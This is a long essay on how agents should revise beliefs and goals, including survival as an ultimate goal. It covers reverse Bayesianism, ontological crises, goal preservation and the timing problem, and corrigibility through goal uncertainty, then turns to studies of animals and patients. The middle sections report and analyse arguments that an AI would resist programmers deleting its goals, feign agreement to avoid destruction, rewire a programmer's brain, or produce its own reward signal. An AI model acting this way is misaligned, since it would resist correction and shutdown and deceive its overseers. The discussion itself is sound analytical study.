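Assigning a probability of zero causes problems because Bayes's rule divides by the probability of the observation. If the patient had been certain that she would die within the year, the rule would have required her to divide by zero when she survived. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero also stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero.

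An outcome that the agent has never considered poses a different problem. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø give the example of Columbus, who could plan for reaching India, turning back or drowning, but not for finding a new continent. He had assigned no probability to a new continent, not even zero, so he had no old probability to replace.

### Making room for a new possibility

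Karni and Vierø point out that in the standard theory an agent's set of possibilities can only shrink, since each observation rules some of them out. In their model, the set can also grow. They define a possibility, or state, as a list of what each available action would lead to. If there are two actions, and each can lead to either of two consequences, there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are nine states, five of them new. If it discovers a third action instead, there are eight, because each old state splits in two.

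An agent may also discover a connection between things it already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but it hadn't occurred to them that the bowls could help spread the fever.

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, the probabilities of the old possibilities should keep their ratios when an agent discovers a new one. Suppose an agent has considered only A and B and thinks A is twice as likely, so A has a probability of 2/3 and B has 1/3. It then discovers a third possibility, C, and gives it 0.4. A and B share the remaining 0.6 in the old ratio, so A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.2. If the agent later rules C out, ordinary conditionalization takes A and B back to 2/3 and 1/3. The rule is called "reverse" because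 it runs this process backwards.

The rule doesn't determine how much C should get. Sometimes the agent can work this out by asking what C would have deserved at the start. Suppose the patient learns, a year after her diagnosis, that the laboratory may have confused her sample with someone else's, so that she never had the disease. She had never thought of this. She decides that it would have deserved 5% at diagnosis, and that without the disease she would have had a 99% chance of surviving the year:

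| | Her view at diagnosis | With the mix-up added | After surviving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive form | 90% | 85.5% | 10.9% |
| Mild form | 10% | 9.5% | 57.5% |
| Mix-up | not considered | 5% | 31.6% |

After she hears about the mix-up, the mild form is still a little over five times as likely as the aggressive one. But her chance of living another year rises from 80% to 86%, so she has slightly more reason to save.

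### When the ratios should change

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is compelling in the cases its advocates discuss, but deny that rationality always requires it. They describe someone deciding whether to see a foreign film. She thinks it will be in French or German, with German twice as likely, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy. She might then realize that it could be a drama, which adds a possibility, or that the dialogue could be easy or difficult, which divides the possibilities she already had. Under the rule, she should still consider German twice as likely as French in either case.

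That seems less reasonable once we add some details. Suppose she knows that any drama at this cinema would be French, and she gives drama a probability of 0.4. German then has a probability of 0.4 and French has 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so French has become the more likely language. A defender can reply that the rule should cover only the complete old possibilities, such as a German thriller or a French thriller. The German thriller is still twice as likely as the French one if it was before.

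This reply doesn't help with the question of difficulty. Suppose that thinking about the dialogue reminds her that the cinema caters for language students, who prefer easy films, and that thrillers usually have simpler dialogue than comedies. Thrillers should now seem more likely relative to comedies than they did before, although she has only divided up the old possibilities. The defender could say that she first noticed that difficulty matters and then conditionalized on what she remembered about the cinema.

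Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates revising the set of possibilities from extending one's beliefs to the new set. He thinks we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. Steele and Stefánsson are more pessimistic, because they argue that noticing a new possibility changes how an agent understands the old ones. In general, they think, nobody can separate the beliefs that the new possibility affects from those it doesn't.

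The ratio rule still seems a good default when the new possibility gives no evidence about the old ones. The patient can use it if a mix-up is unrelated to which form of the disease she has, but not if the same careless laboratory ran the test that distinguished the two forms, because then she has less reason to trust the 90%.

Later models relax the rule in several ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out old possibilities as well as add new ones. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several sets of probabilities and acts on the one it trusts most. Becoming aware of something new can make the agent switch to a different set, which looks from outside like breaking the rule. An agent can also prepare for surprises. Karni and Vierø (2014) model one that expects to discover consequences it can't yet imagine and gives them a probability and a value.

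In the 2013 model, an agent's ranking of gambles over familiar outcomes stays the same when it discovers new actions. But when it discovers a new outcome, it must also assign that outcome a utility, which its old utility function doesn't contain. Columbus could value a new continent by how much gold or fame it would bring him, because he already wanted both. An agent has a harder problem if the discovery removes the things it wanted.

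### Goals about things that don't exist

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. It still has a utility function, but it can't apply the function to anything in its new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists.

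Designers could avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, since the agent will have the same sensors whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc rejects this because designers want the agent to change the world, and the readings are only a sign that it has. An agent whose goal is for a thermometer to show 20 degrees could warm the thermometer and leave the room cold.

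He instead proposes translating each state in the new model into states in the old model. The translation can be uncertain. For example, a new state may correspond to one old state with a probability of 70% and to another with a probability of 30%. The new state's utility is then the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

The agent looks for the translation that makes the two models agree best. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts what an action would do there, and translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same observations. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and has a computer search for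 the translation with the smallest total.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation that the program found in ten runs was:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
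|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end therefore has a value of 1 and every other place has a value of 0, so the agent should walk to the end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places, the answer would be less obvious. The fourth place would then have a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

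De Blanc presents the method as a beginning. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and is impractical to calculate for large ones. The program also found different solutions depending on where it started. In a more complicated case, two agents that began with the same goal and adopted the same new theory might end up with different goals.

### An agent that was wrong about itself

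An agent that wants to survive faces the same problem if it learns that its idea of a self was mistaken. Suppose a man believes he survives as long as his soul remains in his body. His model has three states: alive with a soul, alive without one, and dead. He values the first at 10 and the other two at 0. He thinks a body without a soul would look and behave exactly the same. Then he comes to believe that there are no souls, so his model now has only two states, alive and dead.

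De Blanc's method has to translate "alive" into the old model, where two states fit equally well. Giving each state 50% minimizes the total mismatch, so being alive is now worth 5, and the man's survival has lost half its weight against his other goals. If he had believed in nine ways of lacking a soul, survival would have lost nine-tenths of its weight. This happens because the method compares only the two models' predictions, and the man cared about something that made no difference to any observation.

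People who stop believing in souls usually don't respond like this. They still want to live, and may decide that what they had cared about all along was waking up tomorrow with their memories and their friends. They could be discovering what they already wanted or deciding what to want now, and it may be hard to tell which.

Ordinary cases are easy to translate because nearly every theory of the self counts waking up tomorrow as survival. Cases that the old idea didn't cover, such as Parfit's brain transplants, are harder. Suppose a dying woman values survival at 10 and death at 0. One surgeon offers to transplant half her brain into a new body, with an 80% chance of success. Another offers to transplant each half into a different body, and both transplants are certain to work. The first operation is worth 8 to her. The second is worth 10 if having two successors counts as survival and 0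 if it counts as death. She can't find out which by learning more about brains, because she already knows everything that will happen.

If she wanted to live only to finish a novel, she wouldn't have to settle this. She could ask which operation was more likely to get the book written, and two authors might finish it sooner. A mistaken idea of the self is therefore a much bigger problem for an agent when survival is an ultimate goal than when it is a derived one.

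The unusual cases would be common among software agents. Bostrom suggests that if agents could copy themselves, swap memories and redesign their own minds, it might be more useful to tell them apart by their ultimate goals than by their bodies or personalities. Keeping the same goals would then be an important part of surviving. This seems true of people only to a limited extent, since most of us think a friend who has changed her mind about what matters is still alive.

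### Whether an agent should protect its goals

Translating a goal into a new model is arguably a way of keeping it. Changing the goal itself is harder to justify, and Hume's view of motivation seems to rule it out. On that view, as Bostrom summarizes it, beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without some desire. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, draws a dilemma from this view. If an agent changes an ultimate goal for a reason, the goal must have failed to meet some further standard, and meeting that standard was the real ultimate goal. If the agent has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything.

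An agent may also have a reason to prevent the change. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Omohundro thought this would be true of any efficient goal-directed system. Yudkowsky had given a simple version of the argument in 2001. In it, an AI has three ultimate goals, and its programmers want to delete the third. If it lets them, its future self will pursue only two goals instead of all three. The AI judges these outcomes by its present goals, so it should stop the programmers.

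Bostrom thought an agent's reason to preserve its final goals was in a sense even more fundamental than its reason to survive, but he also listed exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it. It might want to become compassionate, or it might drop a part of its utility function that takes up more storage than it is worth. People who decide to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children now.

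Survival can be an exception. Yudkowsky mentions an AI whose only goal is growth, and whose owner will destroy it unless it changes that goal. Agreeing may serve its present goal better than refusing, though pretending to agree may serve it better still. Likewise, someone whose only goal is to survive should give up that goal if a captor would otherwise kill her for having it.

Protecting one's goals can look strange. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Petersen discusses Sharon Street's account of how such a person, whom she called Hortense, would live. Hortense books a painful operation for Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks Hortense is more like someone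 who changes her ultimate goals twice a week than like one person with an odd preference.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon an ultimate goal without being instrumentally irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its ends, but does not require it to have any particular ends. While the agent has the goal, it takes the means to it. After it drops the goal, it stops taking those means, but they are no longer means to anything it wants. So it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

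Philosophers have noticed something similar about means and ends in general. If someone intends to stay in power, believes he must kill his rival to do so, and doesn't intend to kill him, he can become consistent by giving up his intention to stay in power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* records the objection that this may seem more like escaping the requirement to intend the necessary means to one's ends than complying with it.

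In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an online discussion of the paper, one critic gives the example of Marian, a painter who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows her choice will prevent it.

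Southan and colleagues consider this objection. They agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, so Marian shouldn't throw away the paint. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the agent fails, it no longer has the goal. But losing the goal affects the wall in the same way as losing the paint. If a colleague were going to do the second day's work, Marian would have good reason to make sure the colleague still wanted to do it. It is hard to see why she should care less about her own motivation.

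The disagreement seems to lie in Southan's claim, made in the discussion, that an agent could use its present goal to judge the future and still decide that failure won't matter once it no longer has the goal. Whether that makes sense depends on what the agent wants. Marian may want the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares tomorrow, or only if she does. Someone planning to have soup for lunch tomorrow usually has the second kind of desire, and wouldn't take a pill to make sure she still wanted soup. Such desires resemble the ones Williams called conditional, but they depend on the desire lasting rather than on the person staying alive.

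A small calculation shows the difference. An agent wants paperclips and can make ten a day for two days. It can keep this goal, or switch overnight to wanting cakes and make ten of those on the second day. If it judges both days by its present goal, keeping the goal scores 20 and switching scores 10. If it judges each day by whatever goal it will have then, both options score 20, and it has no reason to prefer either. (One commenter pointed out that an agent of the second kind would want to switch to a goal that was very easy to achieve.)

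The standard calculation of expected utility uses the agent's present utility function throughout, so Omohundro and Bostrom are right about agents that follow it. Southan and colleagues are right that consistency between means and ends doesn't by itself require an agent to follow it. Southan also says he isn't predicting that AIs will abandon their goals, and that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it.

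The same distinction applies to survival. Suppose a woman expects an illness to take away her wish to live. If she wants to be alive next year whether or not she will want it then, she has reason to ask her friends to protect her from herself, much as Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast. If she wants to live only while she still has that wish, she has no such reason. Neither attitude seems irrational. But even if an agent ought to protect its present goals, that doesn't make them good, since the argument applies as much to a machine that wants only paperclips as to a doctor.

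### Learning which ends are worth having

Some philosophers think that people can learn from experience what to want for its own sake. John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that people can't judge the value of an end without considering what it takes to reach it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about people who discovered roast pork when a house burned down with pigs inside, and then burned down houses whenever they wanted more.

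The story gives a good reason to consider the means, but a follower of Hume can easily explain it. The villagers also wanted somewhere to live, so they had to weigh the pork against the houses. Their ultimate goals could have stayed the same.

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson argued that people can reason about their ultimate ends by making them more specific and seeing how well they fit together. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argued that people find out what matters by trying things, and that pleasure and disappointment work rather like observations. Someone who could only pursue the goals she already had would do badly in unfamiliar circumstances, because she formed those goals without knowing what they would offer.

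Suppose an actor has always wanted to be famous, becomes famous and finds it empty. On Millgram's view, she has learned that fame isn't worth having for its own sake. On Hume's view, if she wanted fame because she expected to enjoy it, it was a derived goal and she has learned a fact about what she enjoys. If instead she wanted fame whether or not she enjoyed it, her disappointment is no reason to stop wanting it. But before she was famous, she probably had no definite answer as to which was true.

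Petersen makes a similar point about Scrooge, the miser in Dickens who comes to prefer good cheer to money. Even if we say that Scrooge wanted happiness all along and has found a better means to it, "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from working out how to get it. Petersen quotes Millgram's description of specificationism, the view that "at least some practical reasoning consists in filling in overly abstract ends".

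Even the goal of making paperclips is underspecified. Petersen asks whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the agent has turned all the paper into more clips. He suggests that an agent can answer such questions by looking for coherence, the best overall fit among its possible goals and its beliefs about the world. For example, it can't coherently aim to make paperclips from a material it knows doesn't exist. Coherence gives the agent a standard for revising its goals, and Petersen thinks it is too formal to be a further goal, so it offers a way out of his dilemma.

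This works well for vague goals. A woman who has always wanted to live as long as possible might nurse her father through years of dementia, then decide that she wants to live for as long as she can recognize her children. She hadn't thought about dementia before, so her old goal may not have covered it, and she seems to have improved the goal by learning something.

But coherence can do little to correct a goal that is already precise. Petersen mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula whose aim is to maximize suffering. Someone who wants bare survival above everything else, even with dementia, could be just as coherent, and nursing her father would only teach her what to expect. Experience can correct most people because they want many things and discover where those things conflict. If the woman drops her old goal because it clashes with her love for her children,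 Hume could say that one desire has outweighed another. Saying that she has also learned what is worth wanting may be only another way to describe the same change.

### Treating goals as hypotheses

An agent could also be unsure what its ultimate goal is, and treat experience as evidence about it. Yudkowsky proposed this in section 5.5.1 of *Creating Friendly AI*, after describing what goes wrong without it. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. The programmer objects that this isn't what he meant. If the AI is certain of its goal, it will ignore him, because changing the goal would mean fewer copies. If its ultimate goal is instead for him to be satisfied with its goals, it will plan to rewire his brain to make him satisfied.

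Yudkowsky wanted the AI to think of its goal as it thinks of the colour of the sky. The AI could change "blue" to "green" in its memory, but that wouldn't change the sky. Its description of its goal would likewise be a hypothesis about what it is really supposed to do, which is something outside the AI. Rewriting the description wouldn't change what the AI is supposed to do, and a correction from the programmers would be useful information.

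In his example, the AI is 90% sure that doing X is right. He imagines 100,000 possible cases and counts how often the programmers would comment:

| | They approve | They object | They say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is right (90,000 cases) | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| X is wrong (10,000 cases) | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| New probability that X is right | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% |

Even a brief comment from the programmers almost settles the matter. Their silence is slight evidence for X, because they are more likely to speak up when there is a mistake.

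This uncertainty usually won't affect what the AI does. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description of the goal, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has an 81% chance of being right. The second 90% applies to every other plan too, so it cancels out when the AI compares them. It doesn't cancel out when a plan affects what the AI will learn. Yudkowsky supposes that the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If the right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, asking is worth 4 more than not asking. The AI therefore has a reason to let people correct it, which an AI that was certain of its goals would lack.

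An AI that assigns two possible goals probabilities of 60% and 40% may make the same everyday choices as one that wants both, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Yudkowsky warns that the numbers are probabilities only if the AI could be wrong about which goal is right. If nothing outside the AI determines which goal is right, its real goal will probably be whatever signal adjusts the numbers, and it may try to produce that signal itself. He also admits that his own design involves circular reasoning, since the AI believes that the programmers know what is right partly because they have told it so.

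Petersen describes a related design by the AI researcher Daniel Dewey. The AI considers many possible utility functions, estimates how likely each one is to be right, and acts on their average, weighted by those estimates. Petersen notes that most of the problem remains, because someone still has to specify what makes a utility function right.

Petersen is nevertheless fairly hopeful about agents that have to learn their goals. He argues that software which can copy itself will find no sharp line between itself and its successors, or between its goals and those of its designers. Seeking coherence would then lead it to consider everyone's goals, which he thinks is roughly what ethics requires. But two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. An AI could also fully understand why its designers wanted paperclips without adopting their goals. Petersen gives his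 conclusion only about a 30% chance of being true, and he doesn't extend it to AIs whose goals are simple enough to specify in advance.

A person has no programmers to ask. An agent also needs some idea of what would make a goal right before it can gather evidence about which goals are right, as Yudkowsky found when he tried to derive a goal without starting from one. But people can be uncertain about what they want, and experience can give them evidence about that. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that she values survival for its own sake. Then her projects all fail, and she finds that she still wants to live. She thinks the chance of this was 95% if she values survival for its own sake and 80% if she doesn't, because she might be hoping for new projects. Her confidence that she values survival for its own sake therefore rises only to 54%.

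Accepting a day of neutral experience that could lead to nothing else would be better evidence that she values survival itself. If she starts out 50% confident that she does, and thinks she would accept the day 95% of the time if she did and 20% of the time if she didn't, accepting would raise her confidence to 83%. She would then know more about what she wants, but not about whether she ought to want it. For that she would need something like Millgram's view, on which finding the day worthwhile is some evidence that it was.

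In the meantime, she has to decide how much to risk for other things. If she is 54% confident that survival is worth 10 to her in itself and 46% confident that it is worth nothing in itself, she could weight each value by its probability and treat survival as worth 5.4. This assumes that she can measure both possibilities on the same scale. Her uncertainty also gives her a new derived reason to stay alive, since she can't find out what she wants if she is dead. An AI whose programmers know the answer has less need to survive for this purpose, and if they tell it to shut down, that is evidence about what it was supposed to do.

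## Studies of animals and people

Researchers have to infer an agent's ultimate goals from what it chooses or, if it is a person, from what it says it would choose. Foraging animals are a useful place to start because foraging models make a definite prediction about survival. An animal that expects to end the day short of energy should switch to the more variable food.

### Hungry juncos

Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested this idea in 1980 on yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, one feeder always gave the same number of seeds, while the other gave varying numbers with the same average. The birds preferred the steady feeder when they were getting plenty of energy and the variable one when they weren't.

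*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reported a fuller test on four birds of a related species. In an aviary at 10°C with ten hours of light, a junco eats about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady. Caraco let the birds feed for an hour and a half each morning, after which they still needed 602 seeds. They then went without food for one, two or four hours before the experiment began.

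In each experiment, a bird first visited each feeder 12 times to learn what it offered, and then chose freely 25 times. For example, one feeder might always give three seeds, and the other either none or six with equal probability. Caraco counted a preference only if the bird chose the same feeder at least 18 times.

| Hours without food | Seeds the bird could then expect by dark | Preferred the steady feeder | No clear preference | Preferred the variable feeder |
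|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| 4 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

Two of the birds went through all three conditions, so the switch isn't just a difference between bold and timid birds. But four birds is a very small sample, no matter how many choices each one made.

Gambling also probably would not have helped the hungriest birds much. They needed 602 seeds and could expect 270. The variable feeder never gave more than twice its average, so even a bird that won every time would have finished with 540. A bird could presumably have survived the night on fewer than 602 seeds by using up fat, but wins and losses tend to even out, so one that gambled 90 times between zero and six seeds would usually have ended up with between 210 and 330. A simple tendency to prefer big rewards when hungry would explain these choices at least as well as the idea that the birds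 estimated their chance of lasting until morning.

According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, Lim and colleagues later revised the rule so that an animal with very little energy should stop caring about variability. The juncos' preferences were strongest when they were hungriest. Caraco also reported a reviewer's suggestion that an animal living in a permanently poor environment might do better to use less energy and stay cautious.

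### Whether other animals switch

Most animals don't clearly follow the rule. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies and found that animals usually avoided variation in the amount of food and were sometimes indifferent to it. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a later count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided the variable food when the next patch was close. When the patch was far away, which made food harder to get, they became indifferent to the variation but didn't start to prefer it.

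The 25 failures don't necessarily refute the rule. Houston and Rosenström point out that experimenters may have misjudged which conditions the animals had evolved to expect. The order in which animals choose is a more serious problem. Monkeys and people often return to a gamble after winning and leave it after losing. An animal following the rule would never leave the gamble because of a loss, since losing puts it further from the energy it needs.

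Survival alone also fails to explain some choices that do make biological sense. Rufous hummingbirds preferred a moderately variable food source to both a steady one and a very variable one. One explanation is that a bird needs a certain amount of energy to survive and more to breed as well. Houston and Rosenström illustrate this with a value of 5 for surviving and 7 for surviving and breeding. A steady source that always brings survival but not breeding is worth 5. A moderately variable source that always brings survival, and brings breeding half the time, is worth 6. A very variable source that brings both half the time and death otherwise is worth 3.5.

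They make a similar objection to a study that measured the value of food to honeybees by how many bees survived for 6 or 24 hours without any more food. A worker bee's success in passing on its genes depends on the colony's growth as well as its own lifespan, so even choices that fitted the best model perfectly would reflect reproduction as well as survival.

### States worse than death

Between July 2015 and March 2016, three researchers asked 180 seriously ill patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania how various states of health compared with death. CHIBE's *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*, an account by one of the three on the website of a research centre at the university, explains that the patients used a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death". They rated one impairment at a time. HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously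 ill patients* gives the share who rated each state as no better than death:

| State | Same as death or worse |
|---|---|
| Bowel and bladder incontinence | 68.9% |
| Needing a breathing tube to live | 67.2% |
| Needing care around the clock | 53.9% |

More than 70% thought life in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death.

A person in any of these states is still alive, and usually conscious. If these patients had put survival above everything else, none of them should have rated any state as low as death. Their answers are good evidence that not everyone seeks survival above all else, but survival could still have a modest value of its own, which a bad enough impairment could outweigh.

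The patients were also predicting what life would be like in circumstances that many of them may never have experienced. Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) quotes the researchers' warning that patients may underestimate how well they would adapt.

Interviews can show what people find so bad about these states. SAGE Palliative Medicine (2022) summarises a study of 29 seriously ill older people in which the most common themes were being a burden to loved ones and losing the ability to stay connected to other people. Someone who loses those connections loses much of what Joseph Raz called the content of a life. But a woman who doesn't want to be a burden might prefer to die for her children's sake even though she would still enjoy being alive, so her preference wouldn't show that her life had stopped being good for her.

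Researchers can also ask people to trade length of life against quality, a method called the time trade-off. They might ask how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with a particular illness. This gives a finer measure than a five-point scale, but it is a poor way to find out whether survival has value of its own.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man values a healthy year at 10 and a year of illness at 6 because of what he can do in each. He would then trade ten years of illness for six healthy years, but no fewer. If he also values simply being alive at 1 per year, the ten years of illness are worth 70 to him and each healthy year is worth 11, so he would want about 6.4 healthy years. But he would also want 6.4 if he placed no value on being alive in itself and valued a year of illness at 6.4. If he refused to give up even a day of life to be healthy, he might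 be putting survival first, or he might not mind the illness.

### Living after preparing to die

In the late 1990s, new drug treatments restored the health of many people with AIDS who had accepted that they would soon die. People called this the Lazarus syndrome. As part of a larger study of uncertainty in illness, researchers interviewed some of these patients in six focus groups. The participants talked about returning to the problems of life as well as its joys. They were hopeful, but they didn't know how long the drugs would keep working or whether they would survive.

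In similar interviews reported in 2003, people described waiting for a death that didn't come. Some felt guilty about surviving or couldn't reclaim their earlier lives. They also talked about getting on with living.

The patient in the earlier example who outlived her prognosis could update the probabilities in her calculation and start saving again. These patients had to make the same kind of revision with very poor information. Retraining for a new job, for instance, makes sense only if the drugs are likely to keep working after the course ends. A patient could reasonably start with projects that bring results soon and keep longer ones as options.

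But the interviews also describe a loss of goals, which new probabilities don't restore. A man who has left his job and said goodbye to his friends may get his future back without getting back what he wanted to do with it. We would expect this on David Schmidtz's account of survival, because he thought people need something to live for as well as a wish to live. It is harder to explain if survival was the only thing these patients wanted for its own sake, because the drugs had given them more of it.

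A person can be very glad to be alive and still have no idea what to do next, so none of this means that these people would rather have died. The researchers picked the focus group participants for their experience, so the groups can show what kinds of reaction occurred but not how common each was.

### Giving up goals and taking up new ones

Psychologists have studied failed goals in much larger groups. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* explains the distinction Wrosch and colleagues drew in 2003 between goal disengagement and goal reengagement. Disengagement means withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal that one can't reach, and reengagement means finding and pursuing other goals. The tendencies are separate, so someone may be good at giving up goals but bad at finding new ones. Researchers usually measure both by questionnaire.

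A 2020 meta-analysis of 31 samples tested whether people who easily let go of goals (disengagement) or take up new ones (reengagement) were better off. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) reports that it covered 7,241 people and found that wellbeing had a correlation of 0.08 with disengagement and 0.19 with reengagement, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People who let go easily had slightly less distress (a correlation of −0.12) but hardly any more positive feelings (0.02).

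These effects are small. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.19 means that about 56% of people who are better than average at taking up new goals have above-average wellbeing, compared with 44% of the rest. For disengagement, the figures are about 53% and 47%.

The 2025 analysis was larger, covering 1,421 effect sizes from 235 studies. It rated the evidence low to moderate overall, partly because many studies had measured everything at the same time. Taking up new goals may make people happier, but happy people may find it easier to take up new goals, and having money or free time could help with both. Findings also differ between studies. In *Individual differences in goal adjustment*, people who disengaged more readily had *lower* self-esteem and less positive feeling. *Regoaling*, about parents of seriously ill children, reports that reengagement was associated with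 less depression in some studies and more distress in others.

We also can't tell from a high reengagement score whether anyone's ultimate goals have changed, because a new goal may serve the same ultimate goal as the old one. The 2025 analysis lists three ways to reengage: finding another means to the same higher goal, settling for a reduced version of the old goal, or adopting a new higher goal. A runner with a ruined knee might take up cycling to stay fit, run shorter distances, or learn the piano. If she takes up cycling, she has changed a derived goal and kept the goal behind it. Even learning the piano might be a way to pursue something she has always wanted, such as getting better at a difficult skill.

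Higher wellbeing also doesn't always mean that giving up was the right choice. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* also found that people who disengaged made less progress towards the original goal. Suppose a dying woman could try an unpleasant treatment with a 5% chance of curing her, and that patients who refuse it are happier in their last months. She has an excellent reason to refuse if she mainly wants those months to be good, but she may reasonably accept the misery if she cares far more about living to see her children grow up.

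### Persisting because of past investment

Schmidtz pointed out that a goal a person holds for its own sake can outlast its usefulness. People also persist with something because they have already put a lot into it, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. A forward-looking agent would ignore what it had already put in.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another that they expected to enjoy more. The trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be sold or returned. Of 61 students, 33 chose the more expensive trip.

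They also ran an experiment at a university theatre, where the first 60 people to buy season tickets paid either the full $15 or a price reduced by $2 or $7, at random. The final sample was 54, because the researchers left out people who had bought tickets as couples:

| Discount | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
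| $2 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $7 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The people who had paid full price went more often in the first half of the season, but the difference in the second half was not statistically significant. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one, which is odd.

Arkes and Blumer asked students about a company that has put $10 million into developing an aeroplane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a better plane. Asked whether to spend the last 10% of the funds, 41 of 48 students said yes. When the company had spent nothing and was considering putting its last $1 million into such a plane, only 10 of 60 said yes. The researchers worried that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they asked another group about spending $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes.

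However, neither comparison group could get a $10 million plane for $1 million, which is roughly what the first group was considering. A student could answer the questions differently because of this difference in future costs and benefits, without caring about the past. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since there was little point in finishing a plane that nobody would want to buy.

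Later experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, object that the theatre buyers who paid more may have thought the plays were better. To avoid this problem, they told 1,806 people all the possible prices of entering a paid counting task, and picked the price at random after people had agreed to enter. Paying $2 more led people to work only 1.1 minutes longer, on a task that took 13.8 minutes on average. In a second experiment, on YouTube, making people wait longer to skip an advert had no overall effect on how long they watched the video, and some people left before the video started.

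In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) found a clearer effect. People who had earned a 10% chance of $10 by counting letters could swap it for a 20% chance of the same prize. They had no reason to refuse, but 23% did. Among people who were given the 10% chance without working for it, 7% kept it. So about a third of the effect came from already owning the 10% chance, and the rest seems to have come from having worked for it.

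Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) combined 98 effect sizes in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* and concluded that the sunk-cost effect is real, though its size depends on the kind of decision. Replications of related work have had mixed results. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reproduced two of three studies on people's dislike of waste that Arkes published in 1996, while Bogdanov et al. (2026) note that several direct attempts to replicate a sunk-cost effect for mental effort failed.

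These experiments involved tickets and small sums of money, so we can't infer from them how strongly past investment affects people facing death. They are still a reason to be cautious about inferring motives. A man who continues a gruelling treatment after it has stopped helping may want to survive above all else, or he may not want his earlier suffering to have been for nothing.

### Judging a decision by its result

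Evidence that people judge decisions by their results is more consistent. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician went ahead with it. The researchers asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions, from −3 for inexcusable to 3 for clearly correct.

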